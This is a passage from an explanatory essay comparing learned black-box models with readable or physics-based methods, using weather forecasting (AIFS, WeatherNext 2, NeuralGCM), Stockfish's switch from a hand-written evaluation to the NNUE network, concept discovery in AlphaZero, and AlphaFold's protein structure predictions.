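The learned models were mostly more accurate than the physical model HRES across all weather combined. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length, especially the shortest. The learned models predicted heat records too cool and cold records too warm. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if the training data had set a soft limit on their predictions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and that weather centres should keep running physical models alongside them.

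In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) challenge that comparison. GraphCast and the others were trained to minimise squared errors, so they predict an average, like the 35°C in the earlier example. HRES predicts one possible outcome, which may be 40°C. On days that turn out to be record-breaking, an average will look too low even if it reflects the correct probabilities. Zhang and colleagues had recognised part of this problem and added other tests, but they expected ensemble models to have similar trouble with records because those models learn from the same history.

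Wessel and colleagues tested that expectation on heat records in 2022. They compared two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with two versions of the IFS ensemble, one uncorrected and one with a simple statistical correction. The correction uses a formula that anyone could read. It multiplies the ensemble's average by a fitted number, adds a constant and a seasonal adjustment, and also adjusts the ensemble's spread.

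The table uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a record and the outcome (1 if the record occurred, 0 if it didn't). If a forecast gives a 70% chance of a record and the record occurs, the squared difference is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member | Observed records per predicted record |
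|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The uncorrected IFS missed far more records than the learned models. The readable correction fixed most of those misses but predicted too many records. WeatherNext 2 predicted nearly the right number. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every member of the IFS ensemble had forecast only 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles still gave a substantial chance of a temperature close to the one observed.

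These results contradict the claim that learned models must do worse on record heat, but they depend partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Two ECMWF reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, with only 317,268 in common. The learned models did clearly better when checked against one reconstruction, but the results were mixed for the other. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, although they still missed about half of the station records, compared with 62–63% for the IFS. The study covers one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since given its physical ensemble a finer grid.

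*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar improvement in forecasts of cyclone tracks. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the IFS did. But it still underestimated peak winds, which the IFS forecast more accurately.

The critique of averages doesn't apply to the FourCastNet experiment, because all its versions had the same training penalty and differed only in the storms in their training data. The two sets of results may be compatible. A temperature that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Madrid, so a network's training data can include similar conditions from elsewhere. This was the case when Sun and colleagues removed storms from one basin. The test was harder when they removed strong tropical storms everywhere. Nobody yet knows how often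 a warming climate will produce weather unlike anything in the training data from any region.

### What learned models take from physical ones

The learned models' success still depends largely on physical models. AIFS learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with its physical model. It then learned from more recent IFS analyses, and every forecast it makes starts from one. The energy savings apply only to making the forecast, because the centre still has to run a physical model to produce the starting conditions. Wessel and colleagues note that the first models to forecast directly from observations are emerging, but most still depend on physical analyses.

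This dependence has caused distribution shift. In a slide presentation, ECMWF (2026) describes an episode its staff called "Rain Pox", when AIFS began to predict blobs of rain far from any weather system. An IFS upgrade had changed the soil moisture in the starting conditions. Rain makes soil wet, but AIFS had also learned to predict rain from wet soil in a way that made no physical sense. The centre corrected the starting conditions and retrained the network with less emphasis on soil moisture, which also slightly improved its scores.

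The mistake resembles the asthma rule because the network had learned a correlation that worked until the conditions behind it changed. A doctor could delete the asthma term, but an engineer could not find and delete the link between soil and rain in AIFS, so the centre had to retrain the network. Still, meteorologists knew enough physics to recognise the rain as impossible.

Tests before the May 2026 upgrade showed that starting the old AIFS from the new analyses would increase its temperature forecast errors by up to 20%. Clare and colleagues avoided most of this increase by training the new version on samples of those analyses. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) explain in *Farewell to the external AI models* that ECMWF stopped running other organisations' learned models in real time because of the upgrade's effect on them.

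ECMWF has also put some hand-written knowledge into AIFS. The network's final stage now enforces simple limits, for example that rainfall cannot be negative. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), such constraints substantially improved rain forecasts. In the older AIFS, air moved up and down too strongly at the top of the tropical circulation. Clare and colleagues found that correcting this did not directly improve measured accuracy, so they recommend examining the physics of a forecast as well as its errors.

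### NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and learning

NeuralGCM, which a team led by Google researchers presented in 2024, uses conventional physics equations to calculate how pressure, the Earth's rotation and heat move air between large grid cells. A neural network replaces the hand-tuned formulas for clouds, rain, sunlight and small-scale turbulence. The network takes the temperature, wind and humidity in one vertical column of air and estimates how much these processes will change them. The program then adds the changes from both parts to advance the forecast by one time step.

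The developers trained the network while it was connected to the equations, so training adjusted its weights to reduce errors in the finished forecast. If the temperature at one location rises by 0.5°C in a time step, a meteorologist can see that, say, 0.3°C came from the equations and 0.2°C from the network. They can trace the equations' contribution to its physical causes, but not the network's. The network handles only processes for which physicists had just rough formulas.

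Zhang and colleagues hope that hybrids will combine the efficiency of machine learning with the ability of physics-based models to extrapolate. NeuralGCM only partly fulfils that hope, since its developers reported that it does not extrapolate to climates very different from today's. Wessel and colleagues could not include it in their main heat test because it doesn't predict near-ground temperatures, and its forecasts were available only on a grid with points up to about 165 km apart.

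### When results are enough

In *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, Rodu and Baiocchi (2020) set out four conditions under which outcome validation is enough to justify using a model. The conditions concern the problem rather than the algorithm, and whether they are met depends on whose interests count. Rodu and Baiocchi argue that if any condition fails, people need to examine how the model works before they use it.

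Their condition of *measurement* is that people can compare predictions with what happens. Forecasters can check Thursday's forecast on Thursday, and the forecast doesn't change the weather. By contrast, jailing a defendant prevents anyone from learning whether he would have been rearrested. But forecasts of extremes are harder to check, as the two conflicting lists of heat records show.

*Adaptability* means being able to correct the model soon enough to be useful. ECMWF gets new results every day, and it has retrained AIFS in response to faults. Retraining helps with a recurring error such as Rain Pox, but not with a storm unlike any before it, because the correction would come after the damage was done.

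*Agnosis* is a willingness to accept a model that may conflict with what people believe about the problem, including their moral beliefs. Rodu and Baiocchi think predictions of reoffending don't meet this condition, because a defendant is owed an explanation. There is no such obligation with a weather forecast, and most users don't mind how a program produced it. Meteorologists may be less willing to accept a forecast that breaks the laws of motion.

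*Resilience* is the ability to tolerate the errors that build up while the model is in use. An electricity company that buys power every day can accept some bad forecasts if the average improves. For a coastal town deciding whether to evacuate, a year of better temperature forecasts doesn't make up for one missed Category 5 cyclone. Besides average scores, the town's forecasters need evidence about storms outside the training data, from experiments like the one with FourCastNet or from a physical model running alongside the learned one.

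## Evaluating chess positions

Stockfish, a free chess program that plays better than any human, allows a cleaner comparison than ECMWF's physical and learned forecasts, which come from separate systems that also differ in other ways, such as grid spacing. From 2020 to 2023, Stockfish contained two methods for judging a position, one written by people and the other a neural network. Its programmers could switch between them without changing the rest of the program and see which won more games. In 2023 they deleted the hand-written method.

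### A score made of named parts

A chess program can rarely calculate to the end of the game, so it has to stop and estimate who is winning. The simplest method is to add up the values of each side's pieces. Players traditionally value a queen at 9 points, a rook at 5, a bishop or knight at 3 and a pawn at 1.

Stockfish's hand-written method, which its programmers call the classical evaluation, took many other things into account. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, a set of university course notes, reproduces the part for the middle of the game. It is a sum of terms such as mobility (how freely the pieces can move), threats, space, king safety and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). For most terms, the program calculated White's points and subtracted Black's. An invented position might score as follows, measured in pawns:

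| Term | White minus Black |
|---|---|
| Pieces | +1.0 |
| Mobility | +0.3 |
| Threats | +0.2 |
| Space | +0.1 |
| King safety | −0.9 |
| Total | +0.7 |

A player can see that White is ahead on pieces but has an exposed king. King safety matters less once most of the pieces are gone, so the program also calculated an endgame score and combined it with the middlegame score, weighting each according to how many pieces remained. The Chessprogramming wiki calls this technique tapered evaluation. If the middlegame score is +0.7, the endgame score is +1.3 and the game is halfway between the two phases, the result is +1.0.

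Experts chose the terms, and the programmers tuned the weights by playing test games on volunteers' computers. The method was therefore mostly hand-written knowledge, with some numbers fitted to results. It was long, but people could read all of it. A copy of the code, *nlproject / src /evaluate.cpp*, includes a tracing tool that records each term's score, so a user could produce a real version of the table above.

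The mathematician Claude Shannon had described the weakness of this approach in 1950. As Cafiero quotes him, "any chess principle can be contradicted by particular counterexamples". An exposed king is usually bad, but in some positions it doesn't matter, and no list of terms can cover every exception. Chess masters couldn't have supplied the full list anyway because, like MYCIN's doctors, they couldn't state everything they knew.

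### Looking ahead

The evaluation scores one position at a time. A separate part of the program, the search, tries out moves and replies, applies the evaluation to the resulting positions, and works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot affect the choice.

Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black's best reply leads to a position worth +0.5 to White. The program then tries the other move and immediately finds a reply that leaves White at −1.0. Black may have even stronger replies, but the program doesn't look for them because this one is enough to reject the move. If every position has 30 legal moves, two moves by each side can lead to 810,000 positions. A program that happens to try the best moves first needs to evaluate only 1,799 of them to get the same answer.

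Stockfish also takes shortcuts that are occasionally wrong. Stockfish's *General terms* describes futility pruning, which ignores quiet moves when a position is already much worse than one the player can get elsewhere, because quiet moves rarely change the evaluation much. People wrote these rules, and the search still relies on rules of this kind now that a network evaluates positions.

Stockfish is therefore partly readable and partly opaque. Its search produces a main line, the best sequence of moves it has found for both sides, and a player can play through it on a board and test alternatives. This line is a more useful explanation of a move than a score alone. But it ends in a position that the network has scored without any explanation. Nobody could check the whole search either, because on the fastest computers the program examines over 500 million positions a second.

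### The network that replaced the classical evaluation

The network is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", and programmers first used it for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs describe little more than where the pieces are. In the first version that Stockfish used, each side had 41,024 inputs, each standing for a combination such as "White's king is on g1 and there is a black knight on e4". The network converted each side's inputs into 256 numbers, then passed both sets through two layers of 32 units to get one score. It had about 10.5 million weights, and none corresponded to a named idea such as mobility.

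A slower evaluation means a shallower search. NNUE saves time because a move changes very few of its inputs. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, one input switches off and another switches on for each side. The program subtracts the weights of the old input from its running totals and adds those of the new one, without recalculating the rest of the first layer. Even so, Stockfish typically examines about half as many positions a second with the network as it did with the classical evaluation.

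The programmers trained the network on millions of positions that a search had already evaluated by looking a moderate number of moves ahead. At first, those searches relied on the classical evaluation, so the network was learning from the method it would replace. It could overtake that method because a search finds consequences that a static evaluation misses. If the classical evaluation gives a position +1.0 but the search finds that White will lose a knight in three moves, the network's training target is about −2. The network learns to recognise such positions without looking ahead, which gives the search better estimates to start from.

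### What the tests measured

In August 2020 the Stockfish team reported 60,000 fast games between the two versions. The version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Counting each draw as half a point, it scored 63%. Chess players usually express such results as a difference in Elo rating, *d*, where

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A score of 63% corresponds to a gap of 92.8 points, with a margin of error of about 2. In another 40,000 games, with more time and more processing power for each move, the gap was 89.5 points.

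The programmers kept the classical evaluation at first. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived wiki page, they soon found that a hybrid was about 20 points stronger. It used the network when the two sides had roughly equal pieces and the faster classical evaluation when one side was far ahead. But as the networks improved, the gap between the two methods grew to about 250 points.

Stockfish's programmers deleted its classical evaluation on 11 July 2023, according to Soszynski in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their reasons. They thought the classical evaluation was "probably the best of its class", but it took up about a quarter of the program's code and was used only in positions that were nearly decided. They had hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but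 it had not. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the program by between 1.7 and 2.4 points.

| Comparison | Elo gap | Expected score of the stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Network against classical evaluation, August 2020 | 92.8 | 63% |
| Later networks against classical evaluation | about 250 | 81% |
| With and without the leftover classical code, 2023 | about 2 | 50.3% |

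The 2-point loss measures what the classical evaluation still added when the network did almost all the evaluation, not what human chess knowledge is worth. The 250-point gap probably overstates the difference, because the programmers froze the classical evaluation in 2020 but kept improving the networks. The 2020 result is the fairest of the three comparisons because it matched the first networks against a hand-written method that people had refined for years. The networks still won clearly.

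Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the hand-written classical evaluation, which by then was used only for easily decided positions. The release added a second, smaller network to evaluate those positions. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, dropped the smaller network too, because it had performed poorly in some positions.

The programmers compared a hand-written white box with a learned black box, but did not test a learned white box, such as a generalized additive model fitted to the same millions of positions. Such a model might have closed part of the gap, since learned curves were more accurate than the ranges experts had chosen in the pneumonia data. It probably would not have closed all of it, because the value of a chess piece depends so much on where the other pieces are.

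The research on Rashomon sets also gives reason to expect a larger gap between simple and complex models in chess than in Broward County, where noise narrowed it. Chess has no such noise, because the rules fix the result of every position under perfect play. A more complex evaluation can therefore keep gaining accuracy long after a simple one has stopped improving.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In his view, built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, while the general methods, search and learning, keep improving as computers get faster. One of his examples was chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion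 Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search. He gave similar examples from Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Deep Blue is an imperfect example of Sutton's argument because its evaluation also contained thousands of hand-designed features. Stockfish is a better one. The year after Sutton's essay, a neural network with simple inputs outperformed Stockfish's excellent hand-written evaluation, and three years later its programmers found almost nothing in the old code worth keeping.

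The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in 2019 that machine learning still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different place. The convolutional networks used for mammograms, for instance, work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it is in the picture. Brooks also objected that ever-larger computations are expensive. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, argued the same year that a model needs little built-in knowledge if it has enough data, but that people have to fill the gaps with what they know when data are scarce.

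Recent versions of Stockfish give Brooks some support. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gave the network "threat inputs", which encode which pieces are attacking which others. The forum thread *Stockfish TI is coming* quotes the programmers' description of these inputs as pairs of pieces on particular squares. Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. The classical evaluation also had terms for threats and pawn structure. The two releases were up to 46 and 44 points stronger than their predecessors, but both also included other changes, so these gains do not show how much the new inputs contributed. People now choose which relationships between pieces the network receives directly, and training determines how much each one counts.

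Welling's point matters more for tasks other than chess. Programmers trained the network in Stockfish 18 on over 100 billion positions, with evaluations from Leela Chess Zero, another neural-network chess program, and they can get more positions by having computers play more games. The pneumonia researchers and FICO's competitors had only thousands of past cases and couldn't generate more by computer. Stockfish's search also depends on exact rules. It can try a move, calculate the resulting position and take the move back, but no one has rules that give the exact consequences of sending a patient home.

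Chess programmers can also measure small improvements reliably. According to Stockfish's FAQ, accurate comparisons at this level typically need tens of thousands of games, which volunteers' computers can play without harming anyone. The MASAI trial took years to make one comparison of two procedures. Chess is therefore good evidence that learning can surpass the best hand-written knowledge when data are unlimited, the rules are exact and mistakes harm no one, but it gives much less reason to expect the same in lending or medicine.

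A program that only has to win games meets all of Rodu and Baiocchi's conditions for relying on results alone. People who want to improve their own chess need more than results, because they can't use the program's network during a tournament.

### Finding human ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Its network estimates the likely result of a position and suggests promising moves, and a search uses both to choose a move. AlphaZero used no human games in training, so any human ideas it contains must have come from self-play.

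In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts, such as king safety, in AlphaZero's neural network. When the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and the researchers tested whether they could predict the concepts from these numbers. They succeeded for many concepts, a large number of which became predictable during the same period of training, when AlphaZero's opening play was also developing quickly. The network had apparently rediscovered much of what people know about chess. However, predicting a concept from the activations doesn't show how the network uses it, and this method can find only concepts that people have already named.

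In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people did not have. They began with positions where two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned only near the end of its training.

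For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They then looked for a concept vector, which is a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The score has to be higher at each step of the preferred line than at the matching step of the rejected lines, or lower if the plan is meant to avoid something.

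Suppose a layer has three activations. In one comparison they are (2, 5, 1) for the preferred line and (2, 1, 4) for the rejected one. In another they are (1, 4, 6) and (3, 2, 3). The vector (0, 1, 0) counts only the middle activation, so it scores the preferred line higher both times, 5 to 1 and 4 to 2. Many other vectors would too. Schut and colleagues chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to set most weights to zero. One of the layers they studied has 16,384 activations, so without this restriction a vector could combine thousands of unrelated activations.

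### Filtering the concepts

Most of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. One tested teachability, meaning whether a concept could help another player. The researchers collected positions in which the vector explained AlphaZero's choice, then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this weaker version on some of the positions and tested it on others. If the concept was real, the weaker version should improve more than it would after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

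The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers ran both sets of games through the network and found the basic patterns of activation in each. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the human patterns and from the same number of AlphaZero patterns, keeping the concept only if the AlphaZero patterns rebuilt it more accurately at every number tried. This removed another 27.1%, so about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would survive both stages.

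The novelty filter shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but not that no person has ever thought of it. Schut and colleagues accept that any new chess idea will resemble known ones when someone describes it in words.

### Teaching world champions

The researchers used puzzles, not verbal explanations, to show the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

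In one puzzle, a grandmaster played a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could give up the queen, worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6, and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. After studying the concept behind this puzzle, the grandmaster solved two of four puzzles, up from none of four before.

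| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which doesn't match their own counts. That gain would be correct if the player had scored 7 out of 16 after training. The earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives this player's score after training as 44%, which also fits 7 out of 16.

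All four players improved, but the samples are very small. Someone with a steady 35% chance of solving each puzzle would typically score about two puzzles apart on two sets of 12 through luck alone. Only the first player's gain is clearly larger than that. Of the 13 concepts tested, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The overall gain would then still be unlikely to come from luck alone, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

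A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might simply learn that the natural move is usually wrong in these puzzles and look for something stranger. Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility, but argue that world champions already search for unusual ideas. They could have tested this explanation by showing some players unrelated puzzles from AlphaZero's games, much as they did when training the weaker version of AlphaZero. The study also did not measure whether the players remembered the ideas later or won more games with them.

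The study is a proof of concept, as the researchers say. If larger studies confirm it, people could benefit from an opaque model's knowledge without replacing the model or reading its weights. However, the grandmasters received examples rather than a rule they could check. Schut and colleagues were not sure exactly what connected the puzzles for the bishop concept, and their method looks for only one concept, while a plan may involve several. AlphaZero as a whole remained opaque. Its code and games are proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the work on the same program, though they could try the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero's design.

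## Predicting protein structures

When Stockfish's programmers switched to a neural network, their hand-written evaluation was already good enough to beat any human player. Biologists had no comparably good method for predicting the shapes of proteins. After about fifty years of work, their explicit methods still gave only a rough shape for most proteins that had no close relative of known structure. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted most of the shapes in a blind test about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them.

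A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common types. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Myoglobin, for example, stores oxygen in muscle because its shape includes a pocket for an iron-containing molecule (Understanding AI, *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*). Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply from its gene, but measuring its shape can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 100,000 proteins had a measured structure, out of billions of known sequences. Those measurements covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

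### Why knowing the physics was not enough

Physicists understand the forces between atoms well, so in principle a computer could simulate a protein as it folds, but this takes a lot of calculation. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A simulation can follow the forces instead of trying every shape, but it has to recalculate the forces about every millionth of a billionth of a second. A protein that folds in a thousandth of a second needs about a trillion steps, each involving thousands of atoms. Small errors in the force formulas also matter, because the folded shape is usually only slightly more stable than the unfolded chain.

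Fragment assembly needed less computation. Rosetta, a program from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, takes short stretches of a protein's sequence and looks up the shapes that similar stretches form in known proteins. It joins these pieces in many random combinations and keeps the ones that score best on a formula based on physics and on statistics from known structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that physics-based methods had some impressive successes with small proteins but did not scale to larger ones. The most reliable method was to find a related protein whose structure a laboratory had already determined and use it as a template.

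In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but some may have already known the structures they were predicting. In 1994 a group led by the biologist John Moult therefore started CASP, a blind test held every two years. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. Research teams submit predictions, and assessors compare these with the laboratory results without knowing which team made which prediction. After the second round, one assessor said that predictions were no longer certain to fail.

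CASP's main score, GDT-TS, averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. A prediction scoring about 20 is little better than random, one scoring about 50 has the right overall shape, and one scoring above 95 is as accurate as a laboratory model. For hard proteins, the best scores were still around 40 in 2016, after more than a decade with little progress.

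### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related sequences from other organisms. These contain clues about which parts of the chain touch. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 75 are pressed together in the folded protein. If a mutation puts a larger one at position 20, the protein may no longer fit together unless a smaller one replaces its neighbour at position 75. Over millions of years, the two positions tend to change together:

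| Species | Position 20 | Position 75 |
|---|---|---|
| A | small | large |
| B | large | small |
| C | small | large |
| D | large | small |

Biologists had known about this clue for decades, but it was hard to use because positions can change together without touching. If position 20 touches position 50, and 50 touches 75, then 20 and 75 may also change together. Around 2010 researchers learned to separate direct from indirect links by analysing all pairs at once, and neural networks later improved on their methods. DeepMind's first AlphaFold used the clue to win CASP in 2018, when the best scores for hard proteins rose above 60.

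AlphaFold 2 keeps two tables of numbers. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions and represents how they lie relative to each other. A stack of 48 network blocks updates both tables, using each to improve the other. The designers based some of these updates on triangles. If position A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A cannot be more than 11 Å from C, so the network revises its entry for A and C using the entries for the other two sides.

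Another part of the network then builds the shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, places all the pieces at the same point, and repeatedly moves and turns them. It can break the chain so that it can adjust one part without moving the rest. The program feeds the result back through the whole network three times. Finally, a conventional physics program removes small impossibilities such as overlapping atoms, though Jumper and colleagues found that this step did not make the predictions more accurate.

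People therefore contributed the idea of comparing related sequences, the triangles, and a design in which rotating the whole protein doesn't change the answer. The network learned how amino acids attract each other from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, rather than from a formula that people wrote. It also learned from an earlier version's predictions for about 350,000 other sequences, using only the more confident ones. Its predicted structures have correct hydrogen bonds, for instance, although no one gave it a rule for them.

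The network also estimates its own accuracy, with a score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. Jumper and colleagues compared these scores with the measured accuracy of the predictions for 10,795 protein chains that were not in the training data. The two nearly matched on average, so a chain with a predicted score of 90 had a measured score of about 89, but individual chains could differ considerably. The score indicates which parts of a prediction to trust, but it doesn't explain why.

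Jumper and colleagues also converted the output of each block of the network into a shape. For one protein, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the pieces through many blocks before reaching a good structure. These shapes show when the network reaches its answer, but a biologist couldn't learn from them how to predict another protein's shape by hand.

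### The blind test of 2020

AlphaFold 2 entered the fourteenth round, CASP14, in 2020, and its median GDT-TS was 92.4. The error figures in the table leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. The ranking score, which *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* takes from the CASP website, adds up results over all the targets. Baker's group ranked second on this score.

| | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
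|---|---|---|
| Median error, backbone of the chain | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Total ranking score | 244.0 | 92.1 |

The assessors, who knew the winner only as group 427, were suspicious. One remarked that the group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated. Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, had failed for almost a decade to determine the structure of one protein from their X-ray measurements. Such measurements record how bright the scattered X-rays are but lose other information, which a sufficiently accurate model of the protein can supply. Nobody knew this protein's structure, so group 427 could not have cheated on it. Using the group's prediction, Lupas and colleagues solved the structure readily. Other teams' predictions had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be good starting points.

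### What remains unsolved

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report the results of CASP16, held in 2024. For most single protein chains, predictions agreed with experiments about as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. Nearly all the successful teams used some version of AlphaFold.

Other tasks were harder. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to small molecules such as drugs. Its median error for these was just over 1 Å, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider its predictions good enough for a chemist in only about half the cases. Methods for predicting how strongly a molecule binds ranked only about 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten targets had more than one distinct shape, and teams predicted a previously unknown shape accurately for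 only one of them.

For RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, neural networks did no better than traditional methods, and both predicted poorly unless a similar structure was already known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is a lack of training data, since the Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. The best RNA team combined a physics-based method with AlphaFold 3, and the best antibody team also used a hybrid method. Black-box methods therefore do not always succeed where white-box methods fail.

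Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a Chinese team won several categories at CASP17, held in Rome in late 2026, by running a number of prediction programs in parallel and selecting among their answers. Their report draws on an account by one of the team's institutions.

### Holm's case for using black boxes

Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, defended black boxes in science and engineering in 2019, the year before AlphaFold 2's success. When she asked colleagues why they avoided deep learning, most said they did not know how to interpret the results. Holm takes this objection seriously but, like London, points out that people routinely accept human judgements that nobody can fully explain. She describes three situations in which a black box is worth using.

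One is when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the benefit of a right one. In her field, researchers spend long hours outlining objects in microscope images of materials. A network does this imperfectly, but a few wrongly labelled pixels matter much less than the time it saves.

A black box is also worth using when it gives the best results, even if its mistakes can do serious harm. Holm's examples are programs that help radiologists find cancers and, in future, self-driving cars that cause fewer deaths than human drivers. She considers cars more contentious, because a doctor can check a mammogram but nobody can step in before a car makes a life-or-death decision.

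Finally, a black box can prompt new questions. Researchers had trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Further work showed that a network could also predict a patient's sex from such photographs, although no one had noticed that male and female retinas differ. The finding led researchers to investigate how and why the retinas differ, using methods they could interpret. The AlphaZero study also used an opaque model as a source of ideas, but the researchers had to search for them.

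Holm acknowledges that her argument assumes an ideal black box and a user who can judge how serious an error would be and say what counts as the best result. Real models may be biased, fail on cases unlike their training data, or change their answers after tiny changes to the input. These faults can also distort the user's judgment of how serious errors would be. A biased model, for example, may do harm that nobody considered. Above all, she writes that a black box cannot be used to find causes or gain understanding. An engineer and a network may both predict that a bridge will collapse, but only the engineer can explain the prediction with a physical model that others can check.

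AlphaFold meets Holm's condition of giving the best results, at least for single chains. It usually also meets the condition that errors do little harm, since a wrong prediction in early research wastes some laboratory work. Her main reservation applies too, because AlphaFold predicts the final shape without explaining how the chain folds into it. Lupas and colleagues note that the sequence also determines how the protein folds, how it moves, and which other molecules it recognises, none of which AlphaFold 2 was designed to predict.

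### Whether the problem was too hard for people

Lupas and colleagues go further than Holm and ask whether the problem was too hard for the human mind. Skilled scientists had worked on it for half a century, and the method that succeeded was suited to finding patterns too complicated for people to hold in their heads. If it was too hard, insisting on a readable method would have left biologists without accurate predictions for most proteins. Even Rudin's proposed rule would have allowed the black-box method, because no readable model performs equally well.

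Protein structure prediction is the strongest case for black-box methods among the tasks so far, but it doesn't prove that no readable method exists. CORELS can show that no better rule list exists for a given set of conditions, but nobody has searched the possible theories of protein folding that way. AlphaFold also depended on existing human knowledge. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) describes it as built on decades of laboratory measurements and on statistical methods that biologists had gradually developed. People failed to predict the shapes with explicit rules, but they supplied the examples and recognised which clues mattered.

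Lupas and colleagues dismiss the objection that a solution should bring understanding, calling it semantics. That is fair for a chemist who only needs the shape of one protein, but less so for someone who wants to know what will happen when the protein changes, because the answer then depends on what the network has learned.

### Whether the predictors learned physics

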